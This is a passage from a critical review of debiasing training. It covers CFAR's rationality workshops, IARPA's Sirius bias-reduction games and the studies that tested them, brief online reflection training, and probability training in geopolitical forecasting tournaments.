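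He and another commenter were also sceptical about Raven's matrices. The test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and nearly all attempts to raise it through training have failed. Keys could imagine someone becoming a brilliant practical problem-solver with little or no change in score. The critic answered that a performance test at least does not depend on self-report, and that he did better on such tests when calm, which a workshop might help with.

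Keys was right about Raven's matrices and that one workshop was too small. But CFAR ran dozens of workshops. It could have taught one version of a class to a random half of each group and another to the rest, then combined the results over two years. Yudkowsky had described almost this experiment in 2009. CFAR would have learned which of its classes worked best, even if nobody could agree on what rationality was.

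### Why Salamon thought CFAR fell short

In *Comment reply*, Salamon (2022) offered "personal guesswork" about why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as the risks from AI. Her main point was that CFAR kept or dropped a class according to how convinced the staff were, how much students liked it and how much it seemed to change them. She thought CFAR gave much less weight to whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world.

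She had originally expected students to get that test from pursuing their own goals, such as improving their careers or relationships or getting more done at work. But she came to think that in many of these areas, the quickest way to feel successful is to get better at persuading other people or oneself. Someone who wants others to think well of his research can succeed without doing good research, and he lacks the clear check that a programmer gets from running a program.

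Concern about AI did not give CFAR a way to test its techniques either, because nobody could tell within a few months whether a technique had made the world safer. But staff could see right away whether it had made a participant take the danger seriously, consider a new career or trust the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. From 2018 to 2020, CFAR ran workshops for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. Salamon wanted these workshops to impress people, so she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often kept her doubts to herself.

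Her main example is internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between two conflicting views in their own mind. She modelled it on how mathematicians read a textbook. They check that a proof is sound, notice that the result still does not feel true, and go back and forth until they can see why it must be. CFAR led many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI was dangerous, aiming to reconcile what they believed in the abstract with what they actually expected to happen.

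Salamon wrote that she had meant to improve people's reasoning, but that the technique became prominent in some workshops largely because it often persuaded people. She now suspects that it often let the more articulate side of a person out-argue the other, even when the other was right. A man she calls Bob had burnt out working on AI safety. After a session with her, he stopped worrying about burnout, returned to the work, and burnt out again about a year later.

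Bob might have gone back without the session, and Salamon offers several similar stories but no comparison. Still, the mechanism she describes would be a serious fault in any debiasing technique. Kenyon and Beaulac cited experiments in which people who tried to correct themselves found more support for what they already favoured. Internal double crux could have the same effect on someone who wants to be talked into something.

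One person who had learned the technique did not recognise this picture. He remembered being told to stay open to either outcome and to let the wordless side express itself in its own way. He valued the lesson because it taught him to listen to feelings he had ignored, and he asked whether Bob was really typical. Salamon's page of comments contains no survey that could settle the question.

Other commenters thought she was too hard on CFAR. An instructor with experience of its European workshops argued that CFAR had got "quite far", and praised the variety of its classes and the care put into them. He also urged caution about correcting one bias at a time, because people tend to be too optimistic about their plans but also to undervalue distant rewards, and the two errors partly cancel out. Someone who learns only to plan realistically may give up projects that were worth doing. A former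 employee wrote that a workshop had permanently increased her sense of being in charge of her life. She suspected that much of the benefit might take ten years to appear, in which case a one-year follow-up would have missed it.

Some commenters supported the sceptical side. One man, who had attended the first workshop in 2012, recalled thinking at the time that nearly all the apparent benefit came from who chose to attend, and that he was there to meet people. Another noted that Stanovich had published work on testing rationality in 2016 and guessed that almost nobody at CFAR had read it.

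In reply, Salamon listed what she thought CFAR had achieved, including several useful classes and many friendships. She wrote that participants often became more alive and more able to reflect and choose, and that this effect lasted about four days, often followed by a weaker version for several months.

### CFAR since 2020

CFAR stopped running its regular workshops in early 2020, after about 60 of them. CFAR (2025) calls what followed "narrative bankruptcy". Apart from some smaller programmes, the main exception was four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, which CFAR described as experimental in *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall*.

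In September 2025 Salamon announced in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that the workshops would return. She asked people to call the organisation "a" Center for Applied Rationality, since it no longer wanted to look like the only one. The first new workshop ran for four and a half days in California that November, with room for about 25 participants. Fees ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and participants could ask for a refund if they thought two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth it.

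About two thirds of the teaching is old material. According to *More details on CFAR's new workshops* (2025), most of the rest concerns "who-ness", a loose term for a person's pride, energy and sense of being the author of what they do. The workshops no longer teach internal double crux, because Salamon thinks it often harmed who-ness. One new class addresses a classic bias, answering an easier question in place of a hard one. Participants write down the easy questions they have been using to judge one another, then talk to those people to see how far off they were. Few of CFAR's older exercises gave such quick external feedback.

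CFAR has not announced a new study of the kind it ran in 2012 or 2015. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) wrote that "most of our stuff hasn't been verified by RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) and that CFAR also believes in acting on intuition. In an exit survey after the November workshop, participants gave the highest rating to Questing, in which they took ten-minute turns working on a problem of their own while a partner helped. Salamon had also asked readers what data CFAR should collect to measure its effects, and a man who runs surveys of the LessWrong community offered to add questions to his. On its website, CFAR still advertises the 2015 study's finding that life satisfaction increased by 0.17 standard deviations after a year, without mentioning that the study had no control group.

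When a reader asked why CFAR did not run clearly measurable experiments or try weekly courses, Salamon answered that individual training was no longer quite the goal. She wants to create a setting in which people reason well together, and thinks they need about two days to start talking freely. To test whether this works, CFAR would have to observe how people talk and decide in groups, which debiasing researchers have seldom done, rather than measure each participant's biases.

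She also acknowledges possible harm. *CFAR's todo list re: our workshops* (2025) says the old techniques seemed to help with things a person could do in five minutes or through a sudden insight. Some staff suspected that the techniques made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise regularly or learn slowly from a textbook. A survey a year later could have covered both.

Duncan Sabien, who had been CFAR's curriculum director and wrote its handbook, objected most sharply to the return. In the comments on the September announcement, he said he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He thought some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes had undisclosed aims of their own, though this had not seemed to him to be a problem for at least 95% of participants. He declined to give details, and another commenter objected that nobody can answer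 a charge without them. Two former instructors welcomed the return.

Salamon concedes part of this. In the fundraising post, she wrote that at the old workshops she had paid most attention to people who might work on AI safety, donate or spread the ideas. She believes the November workshop avoided the problem, because the instructors felt relaxed and participants found it friendly. Her evidence is the impressions of the people who ran it and an exit survey, the same sort of evidence she blamed in 2022 for misleading CFAR.

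CFAR's next steps may depend on funding. A large majority of its donations used to come from people worried about AI, but Salamon no longer asks for money by arguing that CFAR will help with AI. The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR reported in 2026 that it had missed its fundraising goal but had held another workshop in January and planned the next for September.

One reader of the fundraising post thought CFAR had overlooked a larger change, which was that becoming more rational from 2026 onward would mean learning to reason with AI tools. He argued that a school teaching only unaided techniques was missing much of the subject. He had used Anthropic's Claude to work backwards from a goal and build an adjustable timeline, which made the deadlines feel real to him. He said AI models were also good at rough numerical estimates, and that researchers were trying them as mediators in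 disagreements, for which CFAR teaches its own technique. He added that AI sometimes helped him think and sometimes fed his delusions, and he suspected this was connected to who-ness, which seemed to him close to taste.

His examples fall under what Larrick called technological remedies. They bear on an old difficulty, which is that considering the opposite works when an experimenter prompts people to do it, but people rarely prompt themselves. An AI model can supply the counter-arguments in seconds, and someone could set it up to do so unasked. Without that setup, a person still has to suspect he might be wrong before he asks, and he can just as easily ask for more reasons why he is right. The classes CFAR has described for its new workshops do not cover this.

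## Short training with games and videos, from students to national risk analysts

In October 2011, a few months before CFAR began, the United States government started paying for video games meant to make people less biased. The programme, called Sirius, belonged to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It paid for much that CFAR could not afford, including hundreds of paid participants and an outside laboratory to check the results. Wright State University reported that one contract, with a team led by Boeing, was worth $9.1 million.

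### Why intelligence agencies wanted games

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts wrongly concluded that the country had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005, a commission told the president that the analysts had accepted information that fitted this theory and discounted information that contradicted it. *Debiasing Decisions*, the 2015 paper that reports tests of two of the games, begins with this finding. Bias can also affect analysts when they judge sources they cannot check, explain foreign leaders' actions, or review one another's conclusions.

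Sirius covered six biases: confirmation bias, anchoring, the bias blind spot, the fundamental attribution error, relying too much on representativeness, and projection. The fundamental attribution error is explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, as people do in the Linda problem. Projection is assuming that other people share one's own feelings, beliefs and values.

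Rita Bush, the programme's manager, pointed out in *SIRIUS Overview* that the armed forces often trained with games and simulations but the intelligence agencies did not. In a game, people learn by doing, can fail safely and get plenty of repetition. She also listed the difficulties. Biases had resisted traditional training, nobody knew what made games good at teaching, and there was no standard measure of bias, so researchers had to develop tests along with the games.

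The LessWrong post *Raytheon to develop rationality-training games* asked how, if at all, anyone would test whether another contractor's game made people more rational. IARPA had set targets for the first games of a 50% reduction in bias immediately after training and a 35% reduction eight weeks later. For the second set, the targets were 75% immediately and 65% after twelve weeks.

### What a player does

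*Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* is a game that takes about an hour to play. The player is an amateur detective looking for a neighbour who disappeared after her employer, a pharmaceutical company, committed fraud. In each of the three episodes, the player makes judgements from limited evidence, and the game records how biased those judgements are. Eight of the decisions test for confirmation bias.

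A review follows each episode. Experts define the biases, suggest ways to avoid them and describe professionals who fell for them, such as the analysts who misjudged Iraq. Players rate how biased they were during the episode, then see how biased their decisions actually were and what they could have done instead. Finally, they practise on new problems and find out immediately whether their answers are right.

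In one kind of problem, the player has to find a cause. Someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, it turns out well, and she wants to test whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches the player to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour. If the cake is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason. Many people would instead use honey again, looking for another success. Other problems use Wason's four cards, or ask the player to choose questions for finding out whether a stranger is an extravert, as in the experiment by Lord and colleagues.

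A second game, *Missing: The Final Secret*, has a similar structure and covers anchoring, representativeness and projection. Players who give biased answers in the practice rounds get extra questions.

IARPA also produced a 30-minute video for each set of three biases. A narrator explains the biases, actors demonstrate them, and the narrator suggests remedies, such as looking for other explanations. Viewers get the same general advice as players but no practice or feedback.

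### Games against videos

Morewedge and colleagues tested the first game and video in one experiment and the second pair in another. They recruited people in Pittsburgh, most of whom had some college education, and paid them $30 for a laboratory session and $30 for an online follow-up. They randomly assigned each person to the game or the video. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the session (160 with the game and 83 with the video), and 196 completed the follow-up eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the session (156 with the game and 82 with the video), and 192 completed the follow-up twelve weeks later.

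Everyone took a test of bias before the training, immediately after it and at the follow-up. The researchers wrote three versions of the test and varied their order, so nobody saw the same questions twice. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. For instance, explaining someone's behaviour by their character counted as biased, as did rating oneself less biased than one's peers. They converted the totals to a scale from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased) and averaged the scores for the three biases to get an overall score.

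The first game reduced overall bias by 46% immediately after training and by 35% at the follow-up. It narrowly missed the first target and roughly met the second. The second game's reductions were 32% and 24%, less than half of IARPA's targets. The videos reduced bias by 19% and 20% in the first experiment, and by 26% and 19% in the second.

The table gives effect sizes (*d*) for the drop in bias since the first test. The follow-up was at eight weeks for the first three biases and at twelve weeks for the others.

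| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

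Most of these numbers are well above the average of about 0.3 that Swaryandini and colleagues found across randomised trials with students, but the two are not comparable. The paper's statistics imply that its *d* is

*d* = mean change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

and the usual formula divides by the spread of the scores themselves. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15, and training lowers them by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 in how much people change. The usual formula gives 0.67 and this one gives 2, for the same improvement.

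A more serious problem is that neither experiment had an untrained group. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments can compare the game with the video, but they can't show how much either helped compared with no training. Part of the drop may come from practice with the test.

In the first experiment, the game reduced all three biases significantly more than the video did, straight after training and eight weeks later. In the second experiment, the game did better on projection at both times, better on representativeness only at first, and no better on anchoring. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that feedback and practice gave the games their advantage. The games also took twice as long as the videos, which could explain the difference. However, half of the people assigned to the first game played only one of its three episodes, and their overall bias fell about as much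 as that of people who played all three. This makes length a less likely explanation, but it also makes the value of extra practice somewhat less certain.

Another result supports the distinction between knowing about a bias and resisting it. Participants also took a quiz on recognising biases in short descriptions. After the training in the first experiment, viewers of the video averaged 69 out of 100 and players of the game 59, although the players showed less bias. A school that chose between the two by these scores would have picked the less effective training. By the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same on the quiz.

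The researchers also looked for transfer within confirmation bias. Their test used six kinds of problem, and the game taught only three. Straight after playing, people had improved about equally on the kinds the game taught (*d* = 0.78) and the kinds it did not (0.79), such as judging from a set of cases whether two things tend to occur together. This suggests that players had learned something more general than how to solve the three kinds they were taught. Eight weeks later, though, the gain had shrunk to 0.24 on the taught problems but was still 0.65 on the others, which is odd if the game's lessons caused both gains. Practice with the test might explain some of this, but the study had no untrained group, so nobody can tell.

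### A business case that students did not connect with the game

Even a lasting improvement on bias tests might be useless outside them. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman granted that very long training might teach people to start reasoning when something cues them, but added that "the world doesn't provide cues".

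The same three researchers had tried to meet this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), a study of students at the French business school HEC Paris. The school offered the first *Missing* game to everyone on three graduate programmes as free training in managerial decisions. Nearly all the students signed up, choosing their own session within a 20-day period. In one of their ordinary classes, with different teachers, they also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Some had already played the game by then and others had not, so the researchers could compare them.

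In the case, which is modelled on the Challenger launch, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Withdrawing and engine failure are both expensive. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern. Another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Students must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

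The researchers excluded students who might have known the case, which left 290 participants. Racing was the wrong choice, but 58.8% of the 182 students who had already trained still chose it, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet trained. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained group's rate. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported a 29% reduction, and the researchers repeated that figure in their 2024 article, but the journal's abstract of the paper now gives 19%.

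Because students picked their own sessions, the keenest or cleverest may have trained first. Trained students did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the game itself could have raised their scores. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they controlled for those scores, grades, work experience and English. They also ran a separate analysis of the 50 students who had played within a day of the case, before or after it, since people who chose neighbouring days should be much alike. In this group, 50% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained students. This is good evidence against simple self-selection, but the sample is small and the true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

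The students' written reasons are harder to interpret. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which makes withdrawing the right decision. The game may have made them less eager to build a case for racing, as the researchers believe, or more cautious in general. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but differences in confidence did not account for the effect. A second case, in which the evidence favoured the bold choice, would have better separated the two explanations.

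The evidence on how long the effect lasts is also thin. Students played the game an average of 18 days before the case, but this combines 125 students who had played no more than 11 days earlier with 57 who had played at least 43 days earlier. In the group with the longer gap, 63% decided to race, which is not significantly different from the 57% in the group with the shorter gap. But with so few students, it is not clearly different from the untrained group's 72% either.

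### National risk analysts

Most of these participants were young, and none was known to assess threats for a living. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested the training on people who do. Every five years, governments in many countries ask experts to estimate the likelihood and potential damage of disasters such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In autumn 2022, the researchers attended the conference that concluded one European country's assessment. They promised the analysts anonymity, so they do not name the country.

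Seventy-one analysts took part, and 56 of them completed both tests. The researchers estimate that this was between 50% and 60% of the country's national risk analysts. For comparison, they recruited 118 master's students on courses related to risk, and 116 of them completed both tests. On average, the analysts were 43 and had 19 years of work experience, while the students were 23 and had one year.

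Participants took a test of bias, listened to a 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases and, after a break, worked as a group through the motor-racing case, which had served as a hidden test in Paris. They then took a second test similar to the first. The training took about 40 minutes and, this time, did not include a video game.

The researchers measured confirmation bias with problems like Wason's cards and the cake. Half of each person's test sections were about everyday subjects, and the other half had the same kinds of problem in a setting such as flooding, nuclear safety or terrorism.

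The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students both before and after the training. The researchers had expected this on questions about risk, but it was equally true of everyday questions. Age, education, English and earlier knowledge of cognitive biases did not explain the difference, although 47% of the analysts and 10% of the students reported such knowledge. This result is more encouraging about expertise than the weather forecasters' poor calibration on unfamiliar topics, although the analysts may have reasoned this way before they became analysts.

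Confirmation bias fell after the training on both kinds of question, and by similar amounts in both groups. The reported statistics imply a drop of roughly 0.35 on the scale used in the table above, which is close to the first video's effect on confirmation bias (0.38) and far below the game's (1.09). Even in their best results, the analysts gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average.

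The bias blind spot also shrank slightly, but people's blind spots were unrelated to their confirmation bias. Those who became more modest about their own biases were no more likely than others to improve on the reasoning problems.

The training improved analysts' answers to test questions about national risks, which is a much narrower result than improving their judgements about those risks. An analyst can learn which card to turn over in a puzzle about flood defences without estimating the chance of a flood. The analysts had already finished their assessment when they came to the conference, and the researchers did not compare any later forecasts.

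Like the Pittsburgh experiments, this study had no comparison group that took both tests without the training, and it had no delayed test. The results exclude fifteen analysts, several of whom could not attend both sessions because of work. Heerma van Voss and colleagues argue that the training would bring considerable benefits to policy at low cost, and they rely on the Paris study for the claim that such training carries over to real decisions. The cost is low, but the benefit to policy has not been shown.

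### Three questions with feedback

Other researchers have reduced the training to a few minutes. In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) adapted a ten-minute laboratory lesson for people taking part in experiments online. They wanted a reliable way to make people think more reflectively, so that they could study how reflection affects other judgements. In their experiment with 1,748 people, the training raised scores on a short test of trick questions. One of these asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. (The answer is second.)

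In a later, larger experiment, reported in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 groups of about 200, two of which received no training. People in the training groups answered three questions. One contained a false detail that readers tend to miss, one tested base-rate neglect, and one tested the availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the short version of the training, people saw the correct answer after each question and then an instruction to rely on reflection. In the long version, they also read an explanation of each bias and wrote four sentences about what they had learned.

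Everyone then took a test of five problems, including the bat and the ball and a version of the Linda problem.

| Group | Average correct, out of 5 | All five correct | Effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 2.2 | 9% | |
| Short training | 2.7 | 18% | 0.31 |
| Long training | 3.2 | 26% | 0.58 |

These effects come from randomised comparisons with untrained people, so they are more trustworthy than the larger numbers from Pittsburgh. The median participant in the short version spent only about two minutes longer on the whole study than someone who took the test alone, and the median participant in the long version spent just under six minutes longer.

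The other methods had smaller effects. The effect was 0.18 for paying people for correct answers and 0.19 for asking them to justify their answers. Making them wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering had no effect. Telling people to rely on reason made them report much more reflective thinking (*d* = 0.93) but left their scores unchanged (0.01). Any course that measures success by asking students how well they now think, as CFAR mostly did, could therefore appear to work without improving their thinking.

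Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that the training may have worked because, like the test, it consisted of reasoning problems. The test also came straight after the training, and every question carried a prompt to pause and reconsider. The prompt alone probably did not produce the gains, since similar prompts failed in the groups that had to wait or use reason. But because people had a cue on the screen throughout, this experiment cannot answer Kahneman's objection.

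There is some evidence that training affects more than performance on puzzles. *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* (2025) reports that debiasing training reduced belief in conspiracy theories, both in general and about COVID-19, in a country outside the Western populations psychologists usually study. Conspiracy theories are very different from the bat-and-ball problem, so this transfer would be useful if it lasted.

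### Who has repeated the results

A separate group of researchers also found that a short lesson can improve reasoning. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) explained the logic of base-rate and Linda-type problems to people, who then did better on new ones. They answered each new problem twice, first under time pressure while remembering something else, and then at their own pace. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found the same with French speakers, most of whom solved the problems correctly on their first, hurried answer.

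This complicates the usual account, in which training teaches people to stop and correct a wrong intuition. These participants did not need to stop, because the right answer now came to mind first. If that can happen outside the laboratory, trained people might not need a cue. But the participants had just practised the kind of problem on the test, so the new intuition may apply only to that kind of problem.

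The *Missing* games have less independent support. Outside analysts confirmed the results of the two Pittsburgh experiments using the original data, which makes calculation errors less likely but doesn't address weaknesses in the design. A different training game has passed a stricter check. Its makers found that it reduced bias more than a video did, and that playing it twice improved retention. An independent group then confirmed the main findings with its own bias tests, which the makers had never seen. This makes it less likely that such games only teach people to pass their makers' tests.

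Morewedge and Scopelliti co-wrote the Pittsburgh, Paris and risk analyst studies, and Yoon co-wrote the first and last. The risk analysts' test also drew on the questions from Pittsburgh. This overlap makes the studies easier to compare, but any flaw in the questions would affect several of them at once. Nobody appears to have repeated the Paris experiment, although Sellier and colleagues made their case and data public.

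Creative Technologies also has a financial interest in the two games. Its *MISSING* advertises them to businesses and universities, and James Korris, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, gave the company as his affiliation. The advertisement promises a 19% improvement in "real-world decision-making", but the figure comes from the motor-racing case, in which students made a decision about an imaginary car. None of these studies compared trained people's predictions with what later happened, as forecasting tournaments do.

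## Training judged by accuracy among forecasters and doctors

In September 2011, a month before it began funding games designed to reduce bias, IARPA opened a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament and also used it to run randomised trials of training. Scores depended on what happened, so forecasters could not do well by guessing what the experimenters hoped to see.

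### Scoring a forecast

The tournament used a measure that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes of a question:

Brier score = sum of (probability given to the outcome − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. On a yes-or-no question, the score runs from 0 for someone who was certain and right to 2 for someone who was certain and wrong. Lower scores are better. A person who always says 50% gets 0.5.

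One question from September 2011 was whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such clashes had happened in about 20% of four-month periods. Suppose a forecaster who has been reading alarming news says 60%, then checks how common such clashes are and changes the forecast to 20%. If there is no clash, the first forecast scores (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72 and the second scores (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08.

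| Forecast | Score if there is no clash | Score if there is a clash | Average score if clashes happen 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, before the correction | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 20%, after the correction | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

There was a clash on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A good method can do worse on any one question, so researchers need many questions to compare methods. Over many questions like this one, the correction would halve the forecaster's score. No other answer would do better on average than 20%, so people have no reason to report anything except what they believe.

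A good score requires both calibration, meaning that things a person calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. Someone who said 20% for every four-month period would be well calibrated but would have no resolution, because he would give a dangerous autumn the same forecast as a quiet one.

### Less than an hour of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They received $150 for taking part in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to probability training, scenario training or no training, and also to work alone, alone with knowledge of other people's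 forecasts, or in a team.

Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to start from a reference class of similar past cases, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions, much as intelligence agencies already trained their analysts. The researchers merged the two in the second year and added a section on politics in the third, covering leaders' preferences, institutions and unexpected events.

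*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives results for all four years, including only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. Its statistics imply the effect sizes in the last column.

| Year | Training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement | Effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
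| 1 | Scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.50 |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | Politics added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.32 |
| 4 | Almost the same as year 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.29 |

These effects are about as large as those of the short online lessons that Isler and Yilmaz tested, but they were measured on forecasts of real events over eight to ten months rather than on five puzzles straight after a lesson. The gain in accuracy was still modest. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome of every yes-or-no question a 56% chance would score 0.39, and one who gave it a 59% chance would score 0.34.

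Training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years. Trained forecasters were somewhat overconfident, but less so than untrained ones. The worst errors came when forecasters claimed certainty. When they said 100% in the early days of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

Mellers and colleagues thought it remarkable that such a short lesson helped for so long. But forecasters could reopen the module whenever they liked, so the results show only that having it available helped, not that people remembered it for months.

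In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts explained with reference classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts with no box ticked. The political principles had no such advantage. People chose when to use each principle, and it is easier to find a reference class for a routine election than for an unusual crisis, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Reference classes, which Galef recommended to CFAR's students, still had the best record of the ten principles.

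### Teams and talent

Teamwork helped more than training. The next table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions open for at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
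| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.03, and putting untrained people in teams lowered theirs by 0.07. Team members shared news articles, argued about reasons and encouraged one another. They had also received some extra instruction in group work, so even the "untrained" teams had learned something about weighing evidence.

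The researchers placed the 60 best performers of the first year, called superforecasters, in five elite teams. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been luck. But they also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Because all 60 joined elite teams, there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters to show how much working with other good forecasters improved their scores beyond what talent and effort achieved.

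An organisation that can choose its forecasters may therefore gain more by selecting them than by training them, and selection may not need a year-long tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy. But selection does not help someone who wants to improve their own judgement, or a hospital that has to work with the doctors it has.

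### Whether the gain is real

Forecasters in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two years of data with a statistical model meant to separate ability from these choices. With these controls, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed.

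Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing which questions to answer and when are skills an accurate forecaster must have. She proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. That would settle much of the dispute, but the two sides do not appear to have published results.

In the original analysis, Mellers and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by comparing people only with others who answered the same question. Training still helped when they controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. Choosing questions counts as skill for an investor, who can stay out of markets he does not understand, but not for an analyst who has to answer what the minister asks. The third year's training told people to pick questions on which they had an advantage,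 so some of that year's gain might be useless to the analyst.

Another weakness is that people who stayed for another year normally kept their training condition, so most participants in the second year were not newly assigned. Among new recruits, Chang and colleagues found differences of 10%, 3% and 7% in favour of training in years two to four. The groups were small, with 44 to 119 people in each, and none of the differences was significant on its own.

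*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers used an AI model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in forecasters' written explanations, and compared 214 newly recruited forecasters who had probability training with 199 who had none. Trained forecasters wrote longer explanations, relied more on facts and used more statistical reasoning, as the module had taught them. But they were no more accurate over years two to four (*d* = 0.01). With groups of this size, the true effect could be as large as about 0.2, but probably not as large as the 0.3 to 0.6 in Chang and colleagues' results.

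Tetlock co-wrote this analysis, so hostility to his project does not explain the result. However, Karvetski and colleagues studied only forecasts with an explanation of at least ten words, and training made people write more. The untrained people who wrote enough to be included may have been unusually keen, which would hide a benefit of training.

In their study, people's ratings of the quality of explanations correlated strongly with length (0.62), but length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. A course that grades students on their explanations could therefore improve their essays without improving their judgements.

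The best evidence from outside the original tournament supports training. IARPA ran another competition in 2019, in which forecasters could also use statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that one team randomly assigned its forecasters either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. A third party had recruited the forecasters through an online job site. Those who received training were more accurate (*d* = 0.56). The comparison group also spent time on the subject, so attention alone does not explain the result. The team scored each forecast against others on the same question and day, which removes much of the advantage of waiting for news or picking easy questions.

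The lesson in this study came as a cartoon and also taught people how far to trust the models, so the study was not an exact repeat. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better use of the software. People who saw an animated version did better than those who saw still pictures of the same material, so presentation seems to matter as well as content.

Together, the trials make it likely that less than an hour of training improves forecasts a little. The 12% improvement in the best year is probably more than a newcomer would gain.

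### Teaching doctors to catch their own biases

Like a forecaster, a doctor making a diagnosis judges an uncertain case that later evidence may settle. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reports that autopsies reveal a major diagnostic error in 10% to 20% of cases. Researchers who reviewed misdiagnoses in several settings attributed between 32% and 92% of them to errors of thinking.

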